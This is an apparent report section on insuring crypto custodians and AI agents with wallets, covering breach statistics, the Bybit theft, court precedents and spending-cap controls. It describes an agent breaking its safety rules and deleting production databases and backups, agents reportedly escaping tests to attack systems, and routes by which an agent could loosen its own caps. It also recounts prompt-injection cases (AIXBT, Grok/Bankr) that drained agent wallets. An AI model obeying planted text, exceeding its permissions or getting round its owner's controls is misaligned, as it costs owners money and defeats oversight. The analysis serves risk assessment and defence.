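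The later study, with Szurdi, covered 80 exchanges and recorded activity by quarter. Moore and colleagues counted 27 breaches over 547 exchange-quarters, or 4.9% a quarter. That implies roughly an 18% chance of at least one breach in a year, nine times the 2% in the pricing example. Their rolling estimate peaked at around 30% in late 2013 and early 2014. They found no correlation between breaches and trading volume in the quarterly data, which gave little support to the earlier warning about large exchanges. A breach multiplied the odds of an exchange closing in the same quarter by about 13.

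The study's 18% is too high to use in the example, where it would raise the expected loss to $1.8 million and, with the same loading, the rate on line to about 29%. The study counted insider scams, lost data and legal confiscation along with hacks, and many breaches took only part of the funds. The exchanges were also very young, with a median lifetime of 451 days. A modern custodian with audited procedures should do much better. The underwriter needs to know how much better, and cannot learn that from this study.

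The research also doesn't establish which controls work. Moore and colleagues could test only two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and found that it had no significant effect on exchange closure. Of 20 breached exchanges that adopted it and had archived web pages, at least 15 already had it when they were breached. This isn't very surprising, because two-factor login mainly protects a customer's account and the study excluded attacks on individual customers.

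Cold storage is more relevant, but the researchers had too many gaps in their data to include it in the regression. By a rough count from their list of exchanges, eight of the 31 that advertised cold storage suffered a breach, compared with 12 of the 31 listed as not having it. An insurer would expect a difference in that direction, but one of this size could easily be due to chance, and an exchange might have adopted cold storage only after its breach.

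Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* examined 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022. Only 32, or 4%, had a recorded breach, compared with 25 of the 80 in the earlier study. Security may have improved, but the new sample also includes hundreds of small exchanges whose thefts may never have reached a database, and its breach records stop in 2021. An underwriter can therefore get very different breach rates depending on which exchanges the sample includes. Mukherjee and Moore had information on rewards for reporting security flaws for just 132 exchanges, so they left that control out of their analysis too.

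Yearly theft totals have no denominator. Chainalysis put the value of stolen crypto at about $2.2 billion in 2024 and at $3.4 billion in 2025. Compromised private keys were the largest cause in 2024, at 44%. These totals include thefts from individuals and lending programs as well as from firms that keep assets for clients, and they rise with the price of crypto even if thieves are no more successful. They show how large a loss can be, but they barely help an underwriter decide whether a particular custodian's chance of theft is 0.5% or 5%.

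The standard actuarial way to combine such information is to model how often losses happen separately from how large they are, then simulate thousands of possible years. Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications*, applied this method to attacks on blockchain protocols, the groups of programs that provide services such as lending. An insurer can use the simulation to estimate its average annual losses and its losses in a very bad year, which matter for its capital. Li and colleagues also modelled how losses are related, because developers often reuse one another's code and a flaw in one protocol may exist in many. They still describe pricing as a challenge and the available coverage limits as low. Their data would apply only partly to a custodian, whose main weaknesses are its keys and its people.

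### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest crypto theft on record and made up over two-fifths of the value of all crypto stolen in 2025. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. The ether came from a cold-storage wallet that required several people to sign.

Bybit was making a routine transfer from that cold wallet to one it used for daily business. Its staff prepared the transaction on a website run by Safe, the supplier of the wallet software. The thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website's code so that it behaved differently for Bybit. The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw the expected amount and destination, but the data they signed contained an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet with one under the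 thieves' control. Once the signatures reached the blockchain, the thieves could empty the wallet.

Bybit would have scored well on most of the underwriter's checklist. Nobody stole or guessed a key, and the required number of authorised people approved the transaction. M-of-N approval failed because the signers all relied on the same false display. This is the 0.5% shared flaw from the earlier arithmetic, and adding signers does little to reduce it.

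Other controls might have worked, depending on where they operated. An approved-recipient list on the altered website would have been useless, but a rule in the wallet's own program could have rejected instructions involving an unfamiliar contract. A delay would have helped if somebody had used the time to decode the transaction on a separate computer. Splitting the assets among several wallets would have reduced the loss. With $100 million in each, Bybit would have needed 15 wallets, and the thieves would have needed a fraudulent approval for every one.

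The theft also falls outside the specie cover that Lockton describes, because nobody destroyed or stole a device or copied a key in transit. A broad crime policy might cover such a loss, unless it excludes authorised transfers. An underwriter who priced cold storage only on the chance of losing a device or a key would have missed the cause of the largest loss, although the policy might not have covered that loss.

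### What sets the price

Few claims have reached custody insurers. In its early 2025 report, Lockton describes crime and custody claims as limited and the sector's claims record as generally benign. IMA, another broker, calls custodial risk a major driver of claims in *Digital Risk*. Both could be true if claims are rare but large, though neither broker gives a count. Bybit may be another reason for caution, because a low number of claims can reflect narrow policies and uninsured victims as well as good security.

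Even if no thefts occur, an insurer needs many years of data to show that they are rare. If it sees none in 150 custodian-years (a custodian-year is one custodian insured for one year), it can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a theft is below about 2%. To get below 0.5%, it needs about 600 custodian-years without a theft. An insurer with 50 similar custodians would take 12 years to reach that total, and by then they would all have replaced their software. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which they are not when custodians share a wallet supplier.

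Norton Rose Fulbright's *Protecting digital assets risks* describes the shortage of historical data as a basic difficulty in pricing cover for digital assets, and the insurance market has not organised the little data it has particularly well. Lloyd's requires syndicates to file every policy under a risk code, which it uses to follow the performance of each type of business. It created a code for digital asset custody only in July 2026, in *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (2026), and the code takes effect in 2027. Until then, syndicates have to file custody policies under broader codes. Individual syndicates may have kept good records, but the market has had no separate record of custody premiums and claims.

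Underwriters fill most of the gap with expert judgement. They can rank applicants even if they can't say whether the best has a 0.2% or a 1% chance of loss, and they learn from losses they did not insure. According to Lockton, underwriters ask firms how they would have responded to security incidents at other companies. After the Bybit hack, they could sensibly ask whether a signer can read a transaction on a device that the website does not control, and the answer may be more informative than ten years without a claim.

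Exposure limits then cap an insurer's loss if it misjudges the chance of theft. An insurer that commits $5 million to a custodian loses at most $5 million, whether the true chance was 1% or 10%. Lloyd's handbook sets guidelines for the largest share of a syndicate's resources that one risk can use, so that no single loss threatens the syndicate. Insurers can therefore sell custody cover without a precise estimate of the probability, as long as they don't all make the same mistake about custodians that share a weakness.

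Competition strongly influences the premium. Prices were falling in early 2025, around the time of the largest theft in the industry's history. Insurers had new capital and few claims of their own. WTW, another broker, says insurers are disciplined and reward well-prepared firms with "capacity and rate advantage". But some have relaxed their terms. Inigo's *The Digital Currency Revolution in 2026*, a brochure for the insurer's crime policies, advertises cover up to the full limit without "verified instruction requirements". These requirements, which Inigo calls outdated, make a policyholder confirm a payment request, for example by calling the supposed sender.

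Custody premiums are therefore a much less precise measure of the chance of theft than they appear. Claims data can rule out the very high breach rates of the early exchanges, at least for insured custodians, but can't distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. On the $10 million hot wallet, that is the difference between an expected loss of $50,000 and one of $200,000. Within that range, the price depends on how the underwriter rates the controls and how much competitors want the business.

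## When an agent loses money: theft, manipulation, error and bad judgement

Custody insurers mostly worry that a thief will get hold of a key or that an insider will misuse one. An agent can lose everything it controls without either happening. Its losses fall into five kinds.

- **Stolen credentials.** An outsider obtains the agent's key, or gets into the control panel through which the operator commands it, and moves the assets.
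- **Prompt injection.** An outsider places text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text and sends the assets itself.
- **The agent's own error.** Nobody deceives the agent, but it sends the wrong amount, pays the wrong address or pays twice.
- **A poor but permitted trade.** The agent buys something its owner allows it to buy, at the price it expected, and loses money on it.
- **Exceeding instructions.** The agent's logs show that it had a rule, took the rule into account and broke it. "Knowingly" can mean no more than this to an insurer, which has only the logs to go on.

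Only the stolen credentials clearly produce an unauthorised transfer. In the other four cases the agent has permission to use its key.

The table applies typical policy wording to each kind of loss. It draws on policy comparisons in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, and *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026). The first three columns concern an operator that loses its own assets. The last concerns a firm whose agent loses a client's money, because professional liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes to others.

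| Kind of loss | Specie | Crime | Cyber | Professional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Only for theft at the storage site | Usually, if the policy names digital assets | Investigation and repair; the money only under a crime section | Possible |
| Prompt injection | No | Disputed | Disputed | Possible |
| Agent's own error | No | Usually not | Unlikely | The best fit |
| Poor but permitted trade | No | No | No | Only if the firm was negligent |
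| Exceeding instructions | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Possible |

Specie cover drops out almost at once, because an agent that makes payments needs its key online.

### AIXBT: a break-in, or a trick?

AIXBT is an AI program that comments on crypto markets on the social network X. In March 2025 it controlled a wallet and sent 55.5 ether from it, worth about $106,200, to an outsider. The AI Incident Database's *RXBT* describes an attacker who got into the program's secure dashboard at 2 a.m. and queued two fraudulent prompts. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes the same method and roughly the same sum. Both databases rely on news reports, so they confirm that the story spread beyond the crypto press but are not separate investigations.

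The developer insisted that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). But Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the agent's own X account described being "baited" into sending the money.

Coverage under a crime policy could depend on which version was right. If an intruder broke into the dashboard, this was computer fraud even on a narrow reading, because someone used the operator's system without permission to cause a transfer. If a stranger's public message persuaded the agent, the insurer could argue that nobody broke in and that the agent sent the money voluntarily. The dashboard's access records would be much better evidence than the agent's own account, which seems to have put the loss at only 30 ether.

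### Grok and Bankr: a transfer by message

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people can address publicly on X. Bankr is a separate service whose bot makes crypto transactions when users ask for them in posts. On 4 May 2026 a user got Grok to post a message that Bankr's bot treated as a payment order, and the bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens to an address the user chose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values the tokens at about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000 and attributes the loss to how the AI interpreted the user's text, not to a flaw in a smart contract.

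Bankr had automatically given Grok's account a wallet, as it does for every X account that interacts with it, and it accepted posts from that account as authority to spend. The message came from Grok's account, so the payment was authorised under Bankr's rules, although no person with a right to the tokens wanted it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that nobody compromised a private key.

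It is also unclear who would have made a claim. Bankr's founder said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. An insurance policy needs a policyholder who stands to lose something, but this valuable wallet was created without anyone clearly taking responsibility for it.

The recipient returned about 80% of the money, and the parties disputed the rest. Based on the OECD's range, that leaves a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. An insurer could not count on a similar recovery next time, because this one depended on the recipient agreeing to return the money.

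### Lobstar Wilde: an error with a valid key

The Lobstar Wilde case involved no attacker. An OpenAI employee built the agent in February 2026, gave it a wallet containing $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to *What happens to your money* (2026), an article by the consumer finance site Finder. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money on X.

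*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's maker, pashpashpash, gives the fullest explanation of what went wrong. The name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit, which crashed the agent's session. The agent normally saved important facts before its memory filled up, but the crash did not trigger a save. The maker started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent recovered its habit of giving away tokens from them, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens.

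A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, with a story about a sick uncle. The agent bought roughly $300 of the token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It took the whole balance to be what it had just bought, and sent everything. (The agent itself later put the intended gift at $4, ForkLog reports.)

Crime cover would probably not help the owner. Chubb's guide gives the example of a finance tool that pays the wrong beneficiary, and warns that many crime policies do not cover pure error. The owner might argue that the stranger invented the uncle and so obtained the tokens by fraud. But the stranger asked for $320, so even an insurer that accepted this argument could say that the lie caused only $320 of the loss and the agent's bookkeeping caused the rest.

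### What the tokens were worth

Even if a policy covered the error, it would be unclear how much the insurer should pay. Finder reports a loss of about $250,000, by the agent's own account. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire $441K memecoin holdings* gives $441,000 in its headline, and pashpashpash gives $450,000. The recipient reportedly sold all the tokens for about $40,000. SolanaFloor adds that the price later rose enough to make the same tokens worth almost $550,000.

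Some of the spread arose because the price was moving quickly, but the gap between $441,000 and $40,000 arose because few people were ready to buy. Small tokens often trade against a pool, a program that holds some of the token and some money and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, the quoted price is *y/x*, but a person who sells *n* tokens receives *yn/(x + n)*, ignoring fees. Suppose a pool, invented to fit the reported figures, holds 5.2 million tokens and $44,000. At its quoted price, 52 million tokens are worth $440,000, but selling them into the pool would bring in only $40,000. A quoted price can therefore be accurate for a small sale but far above what a large sale would bring in.

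Custody policies commonly value assets at market price, which works for bitcoin because it trades in large volumes. Using that method for Lobstar Wilde's tokens would pay the owner about eleven times what the recipient raised from them, even though they had cost the owner nothing. A dishonest operator could also exploit it by creating a token, trading it back and forth to establish a price, letting an agent "accidentally" send a large holding to an accomplice, and claiming the quoted value.

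An insurer could instead pay the lower of what the owner paid for the holding and what it would have sold for over a day or two. It would be simpler to cover only stablecoins and a few heavily traded assets, which would exclude little of the business described earlier, since nearly all x402 payments are in USDC.

The policy would also have to specify whether gains that result from a mistake offset the loss. Publicity around this mistake increased trading in the token, and the agent received a share of the fees. pashpashpash writes that by the end of the day the agent's wallet held over $300,000, six times the original deposit.

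### Bad trades and broken rules

Poor but permitted trades are the easiest of the five to classify and the least insurable. If an insurer reimbursed an agent's trading losses, the owner could tell the agent to stake $10,000 on an even bet. Half the time the owner would make $10,000, and half the time the insurer would pay the $10,000 loss. The bet has an expected return of zero, but the insurer would lose an average of $5,000 per bet.

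Existing investor protection has the same limit. Finder notes that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers of failed brokers, does not cover a fall in an investment's value and was not designed for cases where an agent makes a trade in a solvent account that the customer did not intend. Finder also read the terms of five platforms that let customers use trading agents, and all five placed the risk of investment decisions on the customer. If the customer has accepted that risk, the platform may owe nothing, and its professional liability insurer would then have nothing to pay.

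It is not always clear whether a loss came from an error or a bad trade. If an owner asks for "a small position" and the agent buys $20,000 worth, the owner may call the purchase an error and the insurer may call it a bad trade. Robinhood, one of the five platforms, has support staff who can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. An insurer that covered errors but not bad trades would need a record of both the instruction and the agent's actions for every claim.

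The best documented commercial case of an agent breaking its rules involves data, not money. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how the agent broke its safety rules, using a credential with too many permissions, and later admitted it. No malware or intruder was involved. If the credential had controlled a wallet, the agent could have emptied it just as quickly.

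An employee who did this with the company's money might be a thief, and crime policies cover theft by employees. But these policies usually define an employee as a natural person whom the company pays and directs, so an agent might not count as one. Chubb observes that AI systems increasingly function like a delegated employee and that people who suffer harm may hold the company responsible on that basis. That could make the company liable to others, but it doesn't make the software an employee under the company's own crime policy.

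Even with a wider definition, the company would have to show dishonesty. Courts have read this cover strictly and refused to extend it beyond embezzlement to other kinds of misconduct. An agent that breaks a spending rule to finish a task has not obviously stolen anything, and it cannot take the money for its own benefit.

### What courts have decided about deceived employees

No known court ruling concerns an agent manipulated by prompt injection, so the nearest precedents involve employees whom fraudsters tricked into sending money. American courts have disagreed about these cases for years, mostly over whether the employee's own action made the transfer authorised and whether the loss resulted "directly" from the fraud.

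One of the early disputes followed a fraud in December 2014. A fraudster obtained the email credentials of BitPay's finance chief and used them to get the payment company's chief executive and executive chairman to authorise three payments totalling 5,000 bitcoin, then worth $1.8 million. Massachusetts Bay Insurance refused the claim (*BitPay sues insurer after losing $1.8 million in phishing attack*, 2015). According to CIAB (2015), a trade association of insurance brokers, the insurer argued that the loss was not direct and that nobody had hacked into BitPay's own computers to cause the transfer.

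The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc.* (2022) would help an agent's owner most. A clerk at a property management company received emails that appeared to come from her boss. She wired $50,000 and then $150,000 to a fraudster, and became suspicious only when a third email asked for $470,000. The insurer, Hiscox, refused to pay because an employee had started the transfers. A lower court agreed and dismissed the case.

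The appeal judges reversed that decision. They reasoned that starting a wire transfer is not the same as authorising a payment, and that the clerk had no genuine authority to pay the $200,000 because the only approval she had was forged. If sending the money were enough to authorise the transfer, they said, no successful fraud of this kind would count as fraud. They also held that the loss was direct, since the money was gone as soon as she sent it. The ruling assumed that the company's version of the facts was true, and it concerned a policy written in 2012. Hiscox had since changed its wording, which the company believed was meant to reduce the cover.

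Six years earlier, the same court had sided with an insurer in *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*. A pest control company had authorised a contractor to take money from its account to pay its payroll taxes, but the contractor took the money and did not pay them. The judges found that computer fraud required an unauthorised transfer. They said a broader reading would turn a crime policy into a "General Fraud" policy, because almost every business transaction now uses a computer.

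Whether an injected agent is more like the deceived clerk or the trusted contractor depends on how much authority its owner gave it. If the owner allowed it to pay three named suppliers up to $500 a day, and a planted message made it send $50,000 to a stranger, the owner can argue that the agent, like the clerk, had no authority to make that payment. If the owner gave it a wallet and told it to spend as it saw fit, nearly any transfer falls within its authority, and the insurer will cite *Pestmaster*. Narrow written permissions therefore help the owner prove a claim, even when they don't prevent the loss.

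Other courts have split in similar ways. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage* describes a 2018 ruling for Medidata, a company that lost $4.8 million to faked emails. Its policy covered a "fraudulently induced transfer" and the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system. That wording fits prompt injection unusually well, because the attacker's text is data that enters the system and changes what it does. But New York's highest court limited another computer fraud policy to what amounted to hacking, as Crowell & Moring's *Can Human Error Really Constitute Insured Computer Fraud* (2018) explains. A message posted where anyone may post would probably not meet that test.

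In one case, fraudsters exploited a company's automated telephone system to alter the balances on prepaid debit cards, which cost the company $11.4 million. According to Carlton Fields' *New Opinions from Second and Sixth Circuit Courts*, the Eleventh Circuit held that the company's insurance did not cover the loss. The main reason was that the money left the company's account some time after the telephone calls. An agent's payment on a blockchain has no such delay, so the owner would have a stronger case on that point.

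### Whether an agent's output is an "instruction"

Many crime policies also cover "fraudulent instructions", and Chubb advises buyers to check whether AI output counts as one. That depends heavily on the policy's definition. The policy in *Ernst & Haas*, for example, covered electronic instructions that appeared to come from the policyholder but were sent by somebody else, and instructions the policyholder received that appeared to come from an employee.

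A thief who signs with a stolen key fits the first description fairly well, because the network receives what looks like the owner's order. An agent manipulated by planted text does not fit it easily, because the order comes from the owner's system. The second description fits only if the planted text impersonates an employee, so it does not fit when the agent obeys a stranger who does not pretend to be anyone else.

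The same policy required that the instruction direct "a financial institution" to move money from an account there. A blockchain has no institution to receive the instruction, so the owner of an agent's wallet could be right about deception and authority and still lose the claim because of that wording.

### How insurers revised cyber wording in 2026

Cyber policies generally cover losses from a security event, such as an intruder in the network or an employee who accesses files without permission. Zhu points out that an agent can cause a serious loss without a breach, and that a pure performance failure may fall outside the core cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent instead exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. The incident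 looks like a hack, although there was no hacker and the agent had permission to be in the network.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from controlled tests and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they raised the question of whether an AI system can count as an "attacker" under an insurance policy. By August, the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording.

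Insurers were mostly clarifying that existing cyber cover still applied when AI was involved, rather than adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". On that view, if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident, the policy pays as it would for any other cause. Insurers also have a commercial reason to cover AI risks, since customers want them included in their broad cyber policies, according to Beazley.

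Such clarifications do little to cover losses from an agent's wallet. According to Salangsang, new endorsements confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and that a faked voice or video can trigger cover for fraudulent transfers. That cover is for people whom AI deceives, but an agent's owner can also lose money when a person deceives the AI, or when nobody is deceived. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed, which would put Lobstar Wilde's gift and any bad trade outside cyber cover.

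Even when a policy covers a loss, it may pay much less than its headline limit. Salangsang gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for an AI claim. That would still be more than enough for any of the three wallets described here. For most agents that hold money today, the policy's wording is a bigger obstacle to a payout than its limit.

Zhu proposes sorting claims by their main cause and agreeing in advance how to divide a loss that has several causes. Security failures would go to cyber insurers and faulty services to professional liability insurers. Policies would also require the operator to keep logs, approval records and a history of which model version was running. Such records would be useful in a case like AIXBT, where public accounts differ on whether the agent was hacked or fooled.

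Insurers and policyholders have had little chance to test any of this. In a December 2026 interview, Dru Corfield of the law firm SDV Fenchurch said the firm had not yet seen a coverage dispute over an agent that went beyond its instructions (Hughes 2026, *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*).

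## Which custody controls limit an agent's losses

Even if a policy clearly covered an agent's mistakes, the insurer would still need to know how much one mistake could cost. Custodians limit the damage from a bad transfer with caps, recipient lists, delays, reserve wallets and human approval. Some of these controls work on any signer, including software, but others depend on the signers being people.

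Key ceremonies and backups are as useful to an agent's owner as to a custodian, since the owner still has a main key that controls everything. The agent should have only a restricted key, or no key.

### How agent wallets enforce a cap

An agent instructed never to spend more than $2,000 a day can still exceed that limit if a planted message or a crashed session makes it disregard the instruction. Current products enforce spending caps outside the model, in three different places.

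Some custody controls set the spending limit in the code of a smart-contract account, where the owner keeps the money. Under Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, the owner signs a permission that names a spender, a token, an amount and a period. The agent holds the spender's key, and the contract rejects any request that exceeds the remaining allowance. According to Base's documentation, permissions also have start and end times, which in effect make the agent's key temporary, and the owner can revoke a permission early. The contract also shows how much of the allowance the agent has used, so an insurer can check the cap without relying on the owner.

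Other products use a policy engine, which is software that the wallet company runs to check each request before signing it. The wallet maker MetaMask keeps the key in secure hardware that the agent cannot reach. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, its system simulates each transaction, scans it for threats and applies the owner's limits. *Spend limits*, from the agent-wallet company Cobo, describes caps on each transfer and on the running total over an hour, a day, a week or 30 days. Coinbase offers a policy engine as well as its on-chain permissions, which govern only the spending of tokens on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The engine can check any type of transaction, but it runs on Coinbase's own infrastructure, so an insurer has to trust the company or audit it.

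The simplest design is a prefunded wallet, which limits the agent's losses to the balance. In one such product from Coinbase, the agent can pay for x402 services but cannot add funds, change its limits or send money to an address of its choice. A scammer could still set up a worthless x402 service and persuade the agent to buy from it, but could take no more than the owner had put in.

Owners can turn off a product's limits, so an insurer can't rely on the product's name. MetaMask's *CLI setup* describes a Guard Mode with recipient lists and a daily cap, and a "Beast Mode" that keeps only threat scanning. Neither mode applies if the owner brings their own key. The policy would have to name the settings and require the owner to keep them.

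### Lists, delays and reserves

An approved-recipient list would have stopped the Grok transfer, unless someone had already approved the address the attacker chose. It would not have helped Lobstar Wilde's owner, because that agent's job was to give tokens to strangers. Lists suit an agent with a few regular suppliers, but they need maintenance. Under *Custom policies* from Circle, the company that issues USDC, an owner changes a list by resetting the rules for its blockchain and re-entering the ones worth keeping, and could leave one out if hurried.

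Delays are harder to use. An agent that buys data through x402 needs the answer in seconds, so a one-hour wait would defeat the purpose. A delay on large transfers is less disruptive, but it only helps if someone is watching. MetaMask and Cobo can instead hold a transfer until the owner approves it, so it won't go through just because the owner was asleep.

The reserve wallets used in custody can be used with agents almost unchanged. An owner with $100,000 can keep $96,000 offline and give the agent $4,000. The reserve is safe whatever the agent does, as long as only a person can refill the agent's wallet.

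### Controls that depend on people

Human approval works well when transfers are rare, because a custodian's employee can spend ten minutes on a $5 million withdrawal. The busiest agent wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, and checking each for ten seconds would take 88 people working eight-hour days. According to Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Lockton warned in November 2026 that insurers might underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently because human safeguards were becoming less effective. That warning applies much more to human approval than to a policy engine, which checks every transfer before signing, whether there are three a second or three a day.

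Many companies are handling the volume of agents' decisions by having people supervise the agents rather than approve each decision, a change that speakers from the bank BNY and from PayPal described in Finextra's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop*. The payments adviser Jagdeep Sahota was more cautious. He told a panel reported by Nacha (2026), which runs the main American network for bank transfers, that it was too early to let a model decide independently to move money. People in the UK can generally ask for human review of an automated decision (Freshfields, 2026), but the reviewer cannot reverse a blockchain transfer that has already gone through.

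A compromise is to require approval only for payments above a threshold. With a threshold of $500, a manipulated agent could still send twenty payments of $499 and lose $9,980 without approval, so the running total needs a cap too. The person approving a payment also needs accurate information. Bybit's signers approved a theft because the screen showed them a false transaction, and an owner who reads only the agent's own summary of a payment could be misled in a similar way. It is safer for the wallet itself to decode the transaction and show the amount and recipient.

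Separation of duties relies on two employees having different knowledge and interests. A thief has to deceive or bribe both, and each employee risks prison. Having one agent propose a payment and a second approve it gives weaker protection if both are copies of one model, because a message that fools one may also fool the other. Suppose a planted message fools one copy 2% of the time. If the copies failed independently, both would approve the payment 0.04% of the time. If whatever fools one copy fools the other four times in five, both would approve it 1.6% of the time, and the second signature would remove only a fifth of the risk.

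Using a different model for the second check may help, but both models could still read the same planted text. A fixed rule that compares the amount and address with the owner's permissions doesn't use that text. An IMF note on agentic payments similarly separates the layer that forms an intention to pay from the layers that authorise and settle the payment, and it lists correlated agent behaviour among the risks.

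Staff vetting has no direct equivalent for agents. A custodian checks an employee's identity, references and criminal record, and expects the threat of prosecution to deter theft. An agent has no such history and can't be prosecuted. Testing the model gives some idea of how often it will fail, but doesn't limit how much it can lose. Vetting and separation of duties still matter for the employees who can raise the cap or edit the recipient list. A company that lets one administrator do both has a weak control, even if its agent has no access to keys.

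### The bounded-loss argument

If the cap is reliable, an insurer may be able to cover an agent without understanding how it makes decisions. The argument has four steps:

1. Software outside the model enforces a cap on transfers.
2. Transfers stop within a known time after something goes wrong.
3. The loss from one incident therefore has a known maximum.
4. The insurer therefore needs only an upper estimate of how often incidents happen.

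An agent's wallet might hold $100,000, with transfers capped at $2,000 in any 24 hours and an owner who will freeze it within two days of the first bad transfer. A thief who manipulates the agent gets $2,000 immediately and another $2,000 a day later. The freeze comes before the cap allows a third transfer, so the loss is about $4,000. More generally, if the wallet holds *B*, the cap is *C* in any period of length *W*, and the freeze comes within time *T* of the first bad transfer, the maximum loss is the smaller of *B* and *C* × (*T/W*, rounded up).

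If the insurer knows only that the incident rate is between 0.002 and 0.05 a year, the expected loss with no cap and the whole wallet at risk is between $200 and $5,000 a year. With the cap, it is between $8 and $200. If the insurer assumes the highest rate and adds a 60% loading, the premium is $320 with the cap and $8,000 without it.

Even with the cap, the safest owner still pays forty times the expected loss. The cap doesn't help the insurer estimate how often losses will happen, but it makes the overcharge small enough for some owners to accept. A premium of $320 also has to cover the cost of selling the policy and handling claims, so the insurer would probably need a standard form and an automatic check of the wallet's settings.

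An insurer could protect itself equally well by selling a policy with a $4,000 limit on a $100,000 wallet that has no cap, but the owner would then bear the other $96,000 of a total loss. If a cap limited the loss to $4,000, the same policy would cover all of it.

The maximum loss applies to a single incident, and an owner who unfreezes the wallet without fixing the problem can have another incident the next day. An insurer would therefore want a yearly limit, or a condition that suspends cover until the owner has found the cause. The maximum also applies to a single wallet, so it does not limit the total loss when one flaw affects thousands of wallets.

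### Ways around the cap

A cap can fail if the agent is able to loosen it. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, the agent cannot proceed with a flagged transaction until the owner responds in a phone app or through an emailed link. Switching to Beast Mode requires the same approval, while switching back to Guard Mode takes effect at once. Circle confirms a change of limits with a one-time code emailed to the address for the agent's session. Many owners give agents access to their email, and an agent that can open the right mailbox might be able to approve its own request.

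Cobo avoids part of this problem by fixing the limits once the owner has activated them, but according to its documentation, a cap set in dollars fails when the token has no available market price. The engine needs that price to convert the token amount into dollars, and without it the engine skips the cap and lets the operation proceed. New or obscure tokens are the most likely to lack a price, and Lobstar Wilde gave away a token of that kind. A cap set in units of the token needs no price, and for an agent that holds only USDC, it would be nearly as convenient as a cap in dollars.

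Caps can also leave some losses unlimited. Circle's transfer limits apply to USDC, so they would not restrict transfers of other tokens. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* advertises caps per transaction and per session. A session cap of $500 limits the total loss to $500 only if the agent cannot start another session, so an underwriter has to ask what resets the cap as well as how large it is.

Token approvals are a more serious problem. Before an exchange program can swap an agent's tokens, it usually needs an approval, which lets the program withdraw up to a stated amount. Granting the approval moves no money, so a cap on transfers doesn't apply to it. If the agent approves $100,000 for a fraudulent program, the program can withdraw the money a month later, even if the agent has since been frozen, because the approval remains valid until somebody revokes it.

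Some approvals consist only of a signed message, which may not appear on the blockchain until someone uses it. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* says that the daily total excludes these signatures, including those for Permit2, a widely used approval program. It also warns that the total can be imprecise when a transaction doesn't go through MetaMask's own servers, and advises owners to use recipient lists when the system cannot simulate a transaction. Circle's recipient lists cover approvals of USDC and of EURC, its euro stablecoin.

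Coinbase's spend permissions handle this better because the agent's key cannot grant approvals on the owner's account. The agent can withdraw and misuse its allowance, but it cannot withdraw the rest of the balance.

Automatic refills weaken a prefunded wallet's limit on losses, as they do for a custodian's hot wallet. Base's *Use Sub Accounts* describes a small account for one app, linked to the user's main account. By default, the small account can draw on the main one when it runs short. When approving the first such transfer, the user can also grant a continuing permission that lets later payments go through without a prompt. An agent with $500 in its account and permission to draw $1,000 a day can lose much more than $500. An insurer could require the manual setting, under which only the user adds money, or calculate the maximum loss from the permission rather than the balance.

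An agent that trades with borrowed money can lose funds long after it transfers them out of the wallet. MetaMask counts a deposit to Hyperliquid, an exchange for leveraged trading, as money leaving the wallet. If an agent deposits $2,000 a day for 30 days, all within its cap, it will have $60,000 on the exchange. A planted message could then make it place a large leveraged bet and lose the $60,000 in an afternoon, without another transfer. The cap therefore does not limit the loss to $4,000. The insurer would need a separate limit on the total held at exchanges, or could exclude leveraged trading.

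### How soon the transfers stop

The two-day delay before the freeze is the least certain part of the example. The table gives the maximum loss from the $100,000 wallet for different daily caps and delays.

| Cap in any 24 hours | Freeze within 1 hour | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 | $500 | $1,000 | $3,500 | $15,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 | $60,000 |
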